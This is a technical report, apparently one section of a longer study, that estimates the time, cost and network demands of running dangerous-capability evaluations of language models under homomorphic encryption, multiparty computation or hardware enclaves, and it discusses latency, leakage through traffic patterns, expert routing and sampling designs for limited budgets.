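| PermLLM's traffic | 1 TB | 0.2 TB |
| SIGMA's keys for one party, 7B model | 3,100 TB | 600 TB |

The figures for Cachemir and PermLLM are too low because they leave out the growing context, which reaches 60,000 tokens. Cachemir's cache alone would take up about 1 TB.

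Tool output accounts for over 80% of the total in every row except PermLLM's time. In PermLLM, prefilling 1,000 tokens involves no more waiting for messages than generating one token. Shortening tool output would therefore help most with HE or SIGMA, while shortening model output would help more with PermLLM. Models that reason before acting make the decoding part larger. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that thinking made up between 29% and 68% of the output of two such models.

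Without a surviving cache, the parties would reprocess the whole history after each call, for a total of 1.53 million prefill tokens instead of 50,000. This repetition also explains why agents seem to read so much more than they write. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) reports about 355 input tokens per output token for coding agents, compared with single digits for chat. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the ratio is 294 with all input tokens included, but 12.5 without the cached ones.

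The opening prompt can also be large. In traces of a coding agent, *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) found first inputs of tens of thousands of tokens, followed by tool responses of only hundreds of tokens. Park and colleagues' shortcut would help if most of that first input is public.

Compaction, in which the agent replaces its history with a summary when the context gets too long, also reduces the work. About 10% of the recorded coding sessions included at least one compaction. If the agent in the example wrote a 500-token summary after every tenth call except the last, the number of attention scores would fall from 1.8 billion to about 0.41 billion, but the model would have to write 2,000 extra tokens and read them back. A summary may leave out something the agent needs later, so the test should compact the history only when the ordinary product would.

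### Time limits and changing tasks

Zhu and colleagues measured a median speed of about 47 tokens per second for Claude, so 200 tokens take just over four seconds. PermLLM takes ten minutes to generate the same number, and by then a login session may have expired or a one-time code may have changed. If the whole task had a one-hour limit, PermLLM would complete fewer than five of the 50 calls, counting the time for prefill.

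Slowness can also make a model look more capable. If the model starts a password-cracking program in the background, the program can run for ten minutes instead of four seconds before the model's next command.

The evaluator can avoid both problems by pausing the sandbox while the model computes. The evaluator would then advance the sandbox's clock by only the time the ordinary model would have taken, and set limits in this simulated time or in tokens. Simulated opponents, such as the defenders of a computer network, must also pause.

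Live websites and human participants don't pause while a slow secure computation runs. Hydari and Iqbal list snapshots, simulated tools and recorded outputs as ways to keep an environment the same between runs, and these would also help with this problem. But a recording contains only the responses to calls already made, and an agent may make a new one. Slow secure systems are therefore poorly suited to tests that depend on a live service or a person's immediate reaction.

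### What the developer can infer

Fixing the number of tokens in advance hides the length of a single answer. But in a dialogue, the evaluator chooses each message after reading the previous answer, so the message's length and timing can depend on secret content. For example, an observer who sees a conversation end after one turn could infer that the model may have refused.

Tool calls reveal more, partly because the length of an output hints at its content. An output of 15 tokens may be an error message, while one of 5,000 is more likely a file or web page. Three exact lengths between 1 and 1,000 tokens have a billion possible combinations, which could be enough to recognise a task from a public benchmark. Pauses also show how long each tool ran. In the coding sessions, tool calls took anywhere from milliseconds to hours, and the 4% that took more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time.

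McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, studied how much such patterns reveal to an eavesdropper on ordinary encrypted connections. They trained classifiers to pick out conversations about money laundering among unrelated ones. They estimated that for 17 of 28 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of these conversations without false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. For most models, packet sizes alone were enough. Secure computation removes much of this signal, because the amount of data sent at each step doesn't depend on which token the model chose.

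The timing of an agent's work is harder to hide. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy from the volume and timing of traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested teams of agents on ten types of task. Even without any information about data volume, a classifier recognised the task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data. A developer could train such a classifier by running public tasks on its own model, but it would be less accurate on an unfamiliar kind of test.

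To hide the pattern, the parties can follow a fixed schedule. In each slot, the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200, and the parties fill any unused space with dummy tokens. A tool output of 5,000 tokens takes five slots, and the model writes only dummy tokens in the first four. Suppose 30 of the 50 tool outputs have 200 tokens, 15 have 1,000 and five have 5,000.

| Method | Prefill tokens | Decoding tokens | Developer learns |
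|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 46,000 | 10,000 | Every length and the number of calls |
| Pad every output to 5,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 | Number of calls |
| As many fixed slots as needed (70) | 70,000 | 14,000 | Number of slots |
| Always 100 fixed slots | 100,000 | 20,000 | Only the schedule |

Always using 100 slots roughly doubles the number of tokens but multiplies the attention work by 4.6. The parties also need a secret mask so that real tokens don't attend to the dummies, and secret position numbers so that the dummies don't push real tokens further apart.

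To hide how long tools take, the evaluator can wait one minute before every reply. With PermLLM, this would make each slot about 8% longer. With Bel-0, where writing 200 tokens takes 100 seconds, it would make each slot up to 60% longer. If a tool needs more than a minute, the evaluator can fill slots with dummy tokens until the output is ready.

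## Links between facilities in different countries

If the developer and evaluator are in different countries, their messages may have to cross an ocean many times for each token. Under MPC, a token then takes at least

rounds × round-trip time + data / bandwidth + computing time.

The last term covers only the computing that the parties can't do while messages are in transit. This is most of the computing, because each party usually needs the other's message before it can continue. *A Performance and Resource Consumption Assessment of Secure Multiparty Computation* (2018) found that computing and communication delays typically add up within a run, and that network latency hurts performance the most.

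A communication round takes half a round trip when both parties send at the same moment, as in a Beaver multiplication. The estimates below assume that each round takes a full round trip unless otherwise noted.

A better link does not reduce computing time. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small image-recognition models took roughly 50 to 200 times as long under CrypTen as without protection, even on a single machine with no network.

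### How fast can a message cross an ocean?

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, about two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A round trip over 100 km of cable therefore takes at least 1 millisecond. Washington and London are about 5,900 km apart, so a round trip between them would take at least 59 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight cable.

The table compares this limit with the median round-trip times that Microsoft measured between its data centres in June 2025. The distances are approximate.

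| Route | Straight-line distance | Physical minimum | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia–London | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 79 ms |
| California–Tokyo | 8,300 km | 83 ms | 107 ms |
| California–Seoul | 9,000 km | 90 ms | 130 ms |
| California–Hong Kong | 11,100 km | 111 ms | 159 ms |
| Virginia–Hong Kong | 13,100 km | 131 ms | 215 ms |

The measured times are longer because cables take detours and network equipment adds small delays. For example, one of the Pacific cables Microsoft uses runs between Tokyo and Portland, so a message from California would first have to travel north to Oregon. Even with a straight cable and equipment that added no delay, the delay between Virginia and London would fall by only a quarter.

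### Simulated networks and leased lines

Papers on secure inference often report results for a "wide-area network", but they use the term for very different conditions. Ma and colleagues project their results for a delay of 4 milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues chose round trips of 10 and 20 milliseconds to represent Tokyo–Osaka and Berlin–London links. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which adapts a language model to a task under MPC, uses 80 milliseconds, as do Li, Guan and colleagues in the slower of their two main settings for speculative decoding.

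| Setting | Bandwidth | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3.2 Gbps | 4 ms |
| Zheng and colleagues, faster setting | 1 Gbps | 10 ms |
| Zheng and colleagues, slower setting | 0.1 Gbps | 20 ms |
| *SecP-Tuning* | 0.1 Gbps | 80 ms |
| Li, Guan and colleagues, slower setting | 0.4 Gbps | 80 ms |
| Leased line, US East Coast–London | 100 or 400 Gbps | About 80 ms |

Compared with a leased line across the Atlantic, all these settings have far too little bandwidth, and most have far too little delay.

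Leased lines are also fairly cheap. A customer can rent a wavelength, which is one colour of light on a shared fibre. In late 2024, the median price of a 100 Gbps wavelength on the main Africa–Europe route was $32,272 a month, 5.9 times the London–New York price of about $5,500 (Boudreau, 2025, *Customers Are Consuming More Bandwidth Than Ever*). Los Angeles–Tokyo costs 2.8 times as much as London–New York, or about $15,000, according to TeleGeography (2025), the research firm behind these figures. On these two routes, a 400 Gbps wavelength costs 3.8 to 3.9 times as much as a 100 Gbps one (Schult, 2026, *400G*). None of these prices include installation or the local connection at each end.

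Transfers over a fast rented line can still be slow, because an ordinary internet connection sends a limited amount of data before it waits for confirmation that the data arrived. If the limit is 4 MB and a round trip takes 80 milliseconds, the connection carries at most 50 MB per second (0.4 Gbps), however fast the line is. To fill a 100 Gbps line with the same round-trip time, the parties would need to keep 1 GB in transit, usually spread over many parallel connections. *MAGE* (2021) found that parallel connections sped up MPC between two cloud providers in different US states, although variation between connections limited the gain over the longer distance.

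### One token across an ocean

In PUMA's tests with LLaMA-7B, one more input token added about 0.22 GB of traffic, while the second output token added 2.06 GB, probably because the servers had no cache. The table shows how many seconds it would take to send this data and wait for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds, excluding computing time.

| Data and bandwidth | Sending alone | 1,000 rounds, 80 ms | 1,000 rounds, 200 ms | 10,000 rounds, 80 ms | 10,000 rounds, 200 ms |
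|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 GB, 1 Gbps | 1.8 | 81.8 | 201.8 | 801.8 | 2,001.8 |
| 0.22 GB, 100 Gbps | 0.02 | 80.0 | 200.0 | 800.0 | 2,000.0 |
| 2.06 GB, 1 Gbps | 16.5 | 96.5 | 216.5 | 816.5 | 2,016.5 |
| 2.06 GB, 100 Gbps | 0.2 | 80.2 | 200.2 | 800.2 | 2,000.2 |

A line with 100 times the bandwidth saves at most 17% of the time here, and in most cases less than 3%, because each message still takes just as long to arrive.

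To see whether delay or bandwidth matters more, the parties can compare the data they send per round with the amount the line can carry during one round trip. At 1 Gbps and a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds, that amount is 10 MB. A token that needs 0.22 GB and 1,000 rounds sends only 0.22 MB per round, so delay matters more. Bandwidth would matter more only if the same data were sent in fewer than 22 rounds.

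Protocols differ widely in how many successive messages they require. Zheng and colleagues' timings for PUMA suggest roughly 150 to 240 successive round trips per layer, or 4,700 to 7,600 for a 32-layer model. Servers in Virginia and London would spend six to ten minutes per token waiting for messages. PermLLM's 560 one-way messages would take about 22 seconds at a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds and 56 seconds at 200 milliseconds, compared with the 3 seconds measured at 10 milliseconds.

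MPCFormer is an exception because it sends the masked weights again for every token. For a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, it would send about 100 GB per token in about 1,700 rounds. With a delay of 80 milliseconds per round, upgrading the link from 1 to 100 Gbps would cut communication time from 16 minutes per token to about two and a half.

### Homomorphic encryption over long distances

HE largely avoids this problem. In AR-HE, the evaluator sends an encrypted prompt and the keys that the server needs for rotations and bootstraps, then waits for the finished answer. The delay from one ocean crossing in each direction is negligible when each token takes 544 seconds. Kanpak and Unat report that the keys take up 49.63 GiB, or about 53 GB. Sending them in that form would take about seven minutes at 1 Gbps or four seconds at 100 Gbps, and the server can reuse them for later questions.

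Distance matters more if the evaluator chooses every token itself, because each token then adds at least one round trip. For AR-HE this is still negligible, but a system as fast as Bel-0, at half a second per token, would take 16% longer with an 80-millisecond round trip and 40% longer with a 200-millisecond one. Hybrids of HE and MPC exchange messages several times per layer, so they have the same problem with distance as MPC.

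### Experiments between continents

Researchers have run MPC between continents, but the published experiments are mostly old and involve much simpler computations than running a language model. They include those in *QUOTIENT* (2019), *ASTRA* (2019), *STAR* (2019) and *Tetrad* (2021).

| Experiment | Locations | Round trip | Bandwidth | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *QUOTIENT* | Northern Europe, eastern US | Probably about 84 ms | 0.19 Gbps | Neural-network training and prediction |
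| *ASTRA* | South-East Asia, northern Europe, central US | 82–230 ms | – | Prediction |
| *STAR* | US, Germany, Brazil and Japan, in several combinations | – | – | Statistical tests |
| *Tetrad* | Australia, South Asia, South-East Asia, western Europe | 62–275 ms | 0.32 Gbps | Neural-network training and prediction |

*QUOTIENT* reports an average latency of 42 milliseconds. This is probably the one-way time, because Microsoft measured a round trip of 71 to 74 milliseconds on the same route. *ASTRA* counts predictions per second on a local network but per minute between continents, and attributes the difference to delay.

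Even moderate distances can make a larger model much slower. *SSNet* (2024) ran an image-recognition network, ResNet-101, on three machines in Virginia, Ohio and Massachusetts, with latencies of about 10 to 22 milliseconds between them. A prediction took 68.5 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds on a local network and 0.02 seconds without secure computation.

Some organisations already offer MPC services with operators on several continents. The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* reports that TACEO says its network has nodes in the US, Europe and Asia. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists universities in Germany, South Korea and California among the operators of a system for iris scans, but the universities' machines may be elsewhere. No one seems to have published timings for a language model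 generating text under MPC between continents.

### Fewer rounds

Reducing the number of rounds helps most on slow links. *SecP-Tuning* made each update 16 times as fast on a local network by cutting both rounds and data. On a link with 100 Mbps of bandwidth and 80 milliseconds of latency, the same changes made each update 34 times as fast, reducing its time from 7,287 seconds to 211.

Latency limits this approach. At 80 milliseconds per round trip, one second allows only twelve round trips. A 32-layer model would take 2.6 seconds per token even if it needed only one round trip per layer.

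Protocols with fewer rounds tend to require more trust. PermLLM reveals shuffled values to the evaluator, which may put the weights at risk. SIGMA needs a dealer who knows all the masks. The developer and evaluator would have to decide whether the shorter wait is worth these risks.

### Pipelining many questions

While the messages for one question are in transit, the parties can work on another. This is called pipelining. Unlike batching, it doesn't require the questions to be at the same step.

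Suppose a token needs 1,000 rounds of communication at 80 milliseconds each, 0.22 GB of data sent over a 1 Gbps line, and one second of computing. Generating it takes about 83 seconds, and the line is busy for less than two of them. Processing 47 questions at once would keep the line busy almost all the time and produce a token every 1.8 seconds overall, but each answer would still gain a token only every 83 seconds.

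A faster line would now help. At 100 Gbps, computation would become the limit, and the parties could produce a token every second with about 81 questions in progress.

Pipelining requires no extra trust or inspection, though the developer can see how many questions are in progress. As with batching, each question needs its own cache, and a single long agent task runs no faster.

### Sharing a building

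The parties could instead put their machines in the same building. With a round-trip time of 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 rounds take 1 second instead of 800 to 2,000 seconds. *MAGE* points out that the parties can share a location while keeping their machines physically and logically separate.

In *Establishing Cooperative Computation with Hardware Embassies*, Glova, Yang and colleagues (2022) propose that one party place a small tamper-resistant device next to the other party's server. The device's owner stores a secret key on it before shipping it, then uses that key to send inputs and receive results over an encrypted connection. Only these inputs and results have to travel far. In tests on neural-network inference and DNA matching, this setup was on average three times as fast as computing over a long distance, even though the device was five times slower than the client machine it replaced.

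Such a device must erase its secrets if someone opens it. Most devices with this level of protection are small, such as USB drives and security cards, according to Glova and colleagues. A machine with several large GPUs would be much harder to protect, so the parties would probably need locked cages, seals, cameras and guards as well.

Whose secrets are at risk depends on the location:

- **At the developer's site**, the evaluator must trust that nobody will open its machine. A developer who reads the evaluator's shares can combine them with its own and recover the questions.
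- **At the evaluator's site**, the developer has to worry about its weights. In the client-server arrangement, its machine holds them in readable form.
- **On neutral ground**, both parties must trust the host country and whoever runs the building. Someone who broke into both machines could obtain both the weights and the questions, without having to attack sites in two countries.

Both parties would want to inspect the building before the test. They would need to check that no hidden cable or radio link leaves the cages and that the machines exchange only the agreed messages. They would also have to agree on how to erase or destroy the storage afterwards. Splitting the weights into shares before shipping them would reduce the risk to the developer, because no single machine would hold a readable copy.

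### Sending prepared material on disks

The parties can move the random material on disks instead of sending it over the link. By the earlier estimate, 100 answers of 1,000 tokens would require about 270 TB per party using SIGMA's method with a cache and weights masked once. That would fit on nine 30 TB drives. Sending it would take 25 days at 1 Gbps but six hours at 100 Gbps, so disks make sense mainly when the parties lack a fast line.

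The 100,000-token run would need 10,200 TB per party, or 340 such drives. A 100 Gbps line could deliver that in about nine and a half days. The same line would be just fast enough for the 88 Gbps stream that SIGMA would need to receive its material during the test.

Shipping disks doesn't reduce the number of online rounds, and it adds the risk that one party copies the other's disks in transit. That party could then work out all the masks, as if it had colluded with the dealer. The dealer should therefore encrypt the disks and send the keys separately after each party confirms that its disks have arrived. Seals would show whether someone had opened the package, but not whether the dealer had kept a copy of the material.

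### Broken links and restarts

A 1,000-token answer takes 22 hours at 80 seconds per token and 23 days at 2,000 seconds per token. Some interruptions are likely during runs this long.

A damaged undersea cable can stay out of service for much longer than the test takes. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) describes simultaneous faults on several cables in the Red Sea in February 2024. Repair ships had to wait five months because of the threat of attacks on shipping. The lease prices above are for unprotected wavelengths, which have no automatic backup. The parties could rent a second line on a different cable, but that line might be longer and therefore slower.

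Politics can also affect the route. According to the same report, US opposition to direct cables to China has encouraged companies to build cables between the US and South-East Asia instead. Messages between American and Chinese facilities during a test might therefore have to pass through other countries, which would add delay.

If the connection breaks under MPC, neither party can continue alone. The system in *Federated Inference* simply ends the run without revealing a result if one party drops out. For a long answer, the parties need a way to resume:

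1. After each token, each party saves its shares of the new keys and values, along with its place in the random material. For Llama-2-7B, the new shares take up about 2 MB per party.
2. The parties exchange signed records of the last token they completed. After a break, one may be a token ahead, so both return to the last token they both completed.
3. They continue with a remasked cache and fresh random material. If they choose tokens by sampling, they keep the original random draw for the unfinished token.

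This limits the loss to about one token. However, neither party can easily distinguish a real fault from a deliberate disconnection. They could agree on a maximum number of breaks and ask the network operator to confirm each fault. They could also check TeleGeography's database of publicly disclosed undersea cable faults.

A broken link matters much less under homomorphic encryption, because once the server has the prompt and keys, it can finish the answer without a connection. The evaluator can collect the result later. The developer only needs to save the encrypted state regularly in case its machines fail.

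## What a full dangerous-capability evaluation would cost

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or explaining how to make a weapon. It usually combines knowledge questions, longer written answers and agent tasks. Under secure computation, its running time is roughly

tasks × repeats × (input tokens × prefill time per token + output tokens × decoding time per token) / parallel machines.

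Input tokens here are those not yet in the KV cache. The prefill also produces the first output token, so a one-token answer needs no decoding steps. Adding machines helps only up to the number of separate attempts, because the model has to generate the tokens of each attempt one after another.

### How many tokens real tests use

Short-answer tests are small. Rajore and colleagues used 5,153 samples from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. At 100 tokens per sample, the length they used for timing, the samples total about half a million tokens, almost all of them input.

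Agent tests are far larger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, and "Cooling Tower", which involves an industrial control system, in three of ten. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts at each simulation could use up to 2 billion tokens. Performance was still improving at the limit, so a lower limit would have made the model look less capable.

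How much work such a budget covers depends on whether it counts old text again each time the model rereads it. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, agents read 294 tokens for every token they wrote, but only 12.5 of those were new. At these ratios, if rereading counts, a budget of 100 million tokens covers about 0.34 million output tokens and 4.2 million new input tokens. If only new tokens count, the same budget covers 7.4 million output tokens and 92.6 million input tokens, about 22 times as much work.

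Tests with long documents can also use billions of tokens. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reports 433,512 requests to seven models in a test on financial transactions, with 24.91 billion input tokens and 0.90 billion output tokens. Each request averaged about 57,000 input tokens and 2,100 output tokens. Without encryption, the requests took about 2,840 GPU-hours in total. At ROSETTA's speed for an 8-billion-parameter model, generating the output alone would take more than 11,000 GPU-years.

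Large tests are expensive even without encryption. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of running that model on a set of unfamiliar games at between $17,332 and $49,791, depending on the settings. Bel-0 reportedly costs over 600 times as much to run as an ordinary model. With the same overhead, the games test would cost between $10 million and $30 million.

### Three worked examples

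The estimates below use one set of rates for HE and one for MPC:

- **HE decoding:** ROSETTA's rate for Llama-3-8B on one A100, from Yu and colleagues, is 5.18 minutes per token for ordinary answers and 6.79 minutes for agent tasks, which have longer contexts.
- **HE prefill:** THEMIS took 366 seconds for 128 tokens on one H100, or 2.9 seconds per token.
- **MPC:** PUMA took about 20 seconds and 0.22 GB for each additional input token with LLaMA-7B. The estimates apply this rate to output tokens as well, assuming a KV cache.

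The costs assume rental prices of $2 per hour for an A100 or H100 and $5 per hour for each of PUMA's three CPU servers. Each question has 128 tokens.

| Test suite | HE time, one GPU | HE cost | MPC time, three servers | MPC cost | MPC traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 multiple-choice questions, one output token each | 102 hours | $200 | 711 hours | $11,000 | 28 TB |
| 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | 86,300 hours (9.9 years) | $173,000 | 6,260 hours (8.6 months) | $94,000 | 250 TB |
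| Agent suite of 100 million tokens, rereading counted | 41,700 hours (4.8 years) | $83,000 | 25,400 hours (2.9 years) | $380,000 | 1,000 TB |
| Agent suite of 100 million tokens, all new | 912,000 hours (104 years) | $1.8 million | 556,000 hours (63 years) | $8.3 million | 22,000 TB |

All the totals are extrapolated from short runs, and the ROSETTA rate was calculated by adding up parts that were timed separately. The HE times leave out choosing the next token, which takes seconds at most. HE needs little network traffic beyond a one-time transfer of keys.

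The agent figures are probably much too low because contexts can grow far beyond 8,000 tokens. They also cover only 100 million tokens, the limit for a single AISI attempt. Ten attempts at both simulations would take 20 times as much work.

### How far the estimates could be off

Under HE, the time and cost depend mostly on the system. Bel-0 generates two tokens per second on eight B200s, so a million output tokens would take 5.8 days, excluding the prompts, and cost about $5,600 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour. However, Bel-0's limit of 513 tokens rules out 1,000-token answers, so the evaluator would need to split the million tokens into shorter ones. Park and colleagues' system would take just over a year on eight RTX 4090s, with only the last 128 input tokens encrypted. AR-HE would take at least 50 years on one H100, even if the context never grew beyond 33 tokens.

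MPC systems that run on GPUs are faster than PUMA if the parties can supply enough random material. Ma and colleagues timed SIGMA on Llama-3.1-8B with 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and the times fit a fixed 4.5 seconds plus 0.12 seconds per token. If a cached decoding step takes as long as a one-token pass, the 1,000 long answers would take about 54 days. Even if the weights were masked only once, each party would also need about 2,700 TB of random material, based on the earlier estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model.

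Other measured MPC runs were much slower. *Comet* (2025) reports that Llama2-7B took over an hour to generate 16 tokens after a 512-token prompt on a 5 Gbps link, and that communication took more than 90% of the time. That is more than 225 seconds per output token, including the time spent processing the prompt.

The traffic figures in the table leave out most of the communication for attention. The formula fitted to PUMA's BERT-base measurements gives 0.123 MB per pair of tokens. LLaMA-7B has about seven times as many attention heads in total as BERT-base, which suggests 0.87 MB per pair. On this estimate, the 1,000 long answers would require about 810 TB instead of 250 TB. In an agent task with an average context of 30,000 tokens, attention would add 26 GB per token. The smaller version of the agent suite would then require about 120,000 TB, more than 100 times the figure in the table.

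### What would fit into a month?

The table shows how much faster each system would have to be to finish in 30 days on the same hardware.

| Test suite | HE, one GPU | MPC, three servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 multiple-choice questions | Already fits | Just fits |
| 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | 120 times | 9 times |
| Agent suite, rereading counted | 58 times | 35 times |
| Agent suite, all new | 1,270 times | 770 times |

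For the long answers, more hardware is enough. With 120 GPUs, each would process eight or nine answers in a month, and the total cost would stay the same. Batching the questions could also reduce the total time.

Extra machines don't speed up a single agent attempt. An evaluator with 20 GPUs could run all 20 AISI attempts at once, but at ROSETTA's speed each would still take almost five years. If the 100 million tokens in one attempt instead came from 100 separate tasks of equal size, 100 GPUs could finish them in about two and a half weeks.

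### From an 8-billion-parameter model to a frontier model

The estimates above are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the most capable ones. Larger models have more layers and wider vectors, and both increase the work.

By Kanpak and Unat's formula, Llama-3-70B needs 3.7 times as many bootstraps per token as Llama-3-8B when the context is 33 tokens. The larger model has 80 layers instead of 32, which accounts for a factor of 2.5, and its wider vectors roughly double the attention work in each layer. The ratio therefore approaches five as the context grows.

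Matrix products grow faster, because the larger model has almost nine times as many weights. If the overall increase is 3.7 to 9 times, the 1,000 long answers would take roughly 36 to 89 years on hardware as fast as one A100. The larger model would need several GPUs for memory alone.

Reasoning models write much more text before they answer. If a model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each of the 1,000 multiple-choice answers, the test would take 49 years at ROSETTA's speed instead of 102 hours. Without reasoning, the test would finish in days but could greatly underestimate what the model can do.

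### Hiding the choice of expert

Many large models use a mixture of experts. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Chugh's *Mixture-of-Experts* explains that DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts and uses eight at a time, so only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token.

Under secure computation, the developer must not learn which experts the router chose. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *CryptoMoE* that two experts in one layer of DeepSeekMoE were especially active on maths problems. A developer who saw the router's choices could therefore guess the subject of a secret question. The simplest protection is to run every expert and multiply the unwanted results by an encrypted zero. For a model that uses four of 60 experts, this takes 15 times as much expert computation.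 For DeepSeek-V3, this would mean processing all 671 billion parameters for every token, 18 times as many as usual.

*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids running every expert by selecting the weights before using them. Suppose one expert has the weight 3, another has the weight 5, and the router chooses the second. The parties create an encrypted one-hot vector (0, 1), and the server computes 0 × 3 + 1 × 5. The result is an encryption of 5, which doesn't reveal to the server which expert was chosen. The server then runs a single expert with the encrypted weights. This requires the slower multiplication of two ciphertexts, but only for one expert.

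Shen and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with 128 experts and an input of eight tokens. The run took 12.1 minutes and sent 2.9 GB of traffic, compared with 32.3 minutes and 19.1 GB when BumbleBee ran all the experts. The server still has to multiply every expert's weights by an encrypted number, so its work grows with the number of experts. The test model used only one expert per token, and the test machines ran out of memory with 256 experts.

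Zhou and colleagues instead give every expert the same number of tokens. If the router sends an expert too few, the system adds dummy tokens. If it sends too many, the system keeps those with the highest router confidence scores and drops the rest. This was 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast as running every expert on every token, and the models kept 99.2% of their accuracy on average.

The method suits prefill better than decoding. When the model processes only one new token, every expert must still receive at least one real or dummy token, so all of them run. If each token uses four of 60 experts, the system must process at least 15 tokens at once to get the full saving. For DeepSeek-V3 the minimum would be 32. An evaluator could reach these numbers by batching questions, but tokens from different questions would then share each expert's limited places, so a model's answer could depend on the other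 questions in the batch. The evaluator would have to check for this with public questions.

No one seems to have published a timing for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 under HE or MPC. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters processed, the 1,000 long answers would take about 46 GPU-years running only the active experts and about 830 GPU-years running all of them. Memory would also be an obstacle, because one set of shares of the weights would take up 5.4 TB at 8 bytes per number.

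### Private benchmarks so far

TRUCE (Rajore et al., 2024) is the most direct attempt to run a benchmark this way. Its options include MPC, a hardware enclave, and a trusted third party that sees both the model and the questions. The MPC option uses SIGMA on two machines with one H100 each, connected at 24 Gbps.

| Model and test | Samples | Seconds per sample, trusted third party | Seconds per sample, MPC | Total MPC traffic |
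|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, film reviews | 1,821 | 0.0014 | 1.3 | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata, logic questions in Indian languages | 5,010 | 0.0083 | 12.2 | 76 TB |
| Llama2-7B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.053 | 12.3 | 199 TB |

At 12.3 seconds per sample, the whole LAMBADA test would take 17.6 hours, about 230 times as long as without protection. An evaluator could easily wait that long. But this time can't include delivering SIGMA's keys, because by the earlier formula a 100-token pass needs about 206 GB of keys per party, and a 24 Gbps link carries only about 37 GB in 12.3 seconds. The keys for all 5,153 samples would total about 1,060 TB per party and take another four days to send. Rajore and colleagues also timed only ten samples per language model for the unprotected baseline, so the figures are better read as estimates.

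TRUCE tests language models only on single predictions, not on long answers or agent tasks. No published successor seems to run a full benchmark under MPC or HE. Trask and colleagues tested a Google model using an enclave instead.

Hardware enclaves are much faster than either cryptographic method. Switching the H100 to its protected mode made Rajore and colleagues' LAMBADA test only about 1% slower. Enclaves without a protected GPU are slower. In *SpliTEE* (2026), small models took 14 times as long inside Intel's TDX enclave as on an unprotected GPU. An unprotected CPU took 13 times as long, so most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps only the most sensitive parts of the computation in an enclave and takes about twice as long as a GPU alone. Even at the TDX speed of 83 seconds for 800 tokens, a million tokens would take 29 hours. But with an enclave, both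 sides must trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defences against physical attacks.

### Designing a test for a limited budget

At $2 per GPU-hour, $10,000 buys 5,000 GPU-hours. At the HE rates above, that is enough for about 49,000 multiple-choice questions, 57 answers of 1,000 tokens, or an eighth of the smaller agent suite, so an evaluator with this budget would have to change the test.

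Evaluators could use only short answers. A multiple-choice test can show whether a model can identify the next step in a dangerous procedure or the line of a program that contains a security flaw. It can't show whether the model would find the flaw without a list of options, write a working attack, or correct its own mistakes. A low score is also weak evidence of safety if the model normally reasons at length before answering.

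The evaluator could also divide an agent task into stages and run them at the same time on different GPUs. For a 32-step attack, it could prepare 32 starting points, each with all the earlier steps completed. If the stages were equally long, the smaller agent suite would take 54 days on 32 GPUs instead of almost five years on one. The total cost would be about the same. However, the test would no longer show whether the model can plan the whole attack or recover from an early mistake, and it could overestimate the model's ability because each starting point reveals which earlier steps worked.

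To keep long answers within the budget, the evaluator can pick a random subset of the questions and keep its choice secret. With 57 answers, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 answers. A small sample can also miss rare behaviour. If 10 of the 1,000 questions lead to a dangerous answer, a sample of 57 has a 55% chance of missing all 10.

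A weighted sample can make better use of the same number of answers. For example, the evaluator could run half of the hardest questions and one in 20 of the others, then count each hard question twice and each of the others 20 times. *AMLworld-Compact* uses this principle to shrink its test. But a single pass through the smaller test still takes 51 million to 165 million tokens, far too many for any of the secure systems above. Large weights also make the result unstable, since one unexpected answer to an easier question counts as 20.

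Secure runs can also serve as spot checks. The evaluator runs most of the test without encryption, using questions it is willing to show the developer, and saves its secret questions for a small secure test. If the model does much better on the questions the developer could see, the developer may have trained on them or treated them differently.

Suppose the model answers 80% of 1,000 visible multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 60% of 100 secret ones of similar difficulty. The 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Running the secret questions under secure computation would take only about 10 hours on one GPU. Before blaming the developer, the evaluator should run visible questions with and without secure computation to find out how much of the gap comes from errors in the secure system.

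A check of this size would probably miss a gap of 5 points, and it would miss special treatment that affects only long answers or agent tasks. The developer could also train its next model on the visible questions. A stricter version with 1,000 secret questions would narrow the margin of error to about 4 points and take 102 hours.
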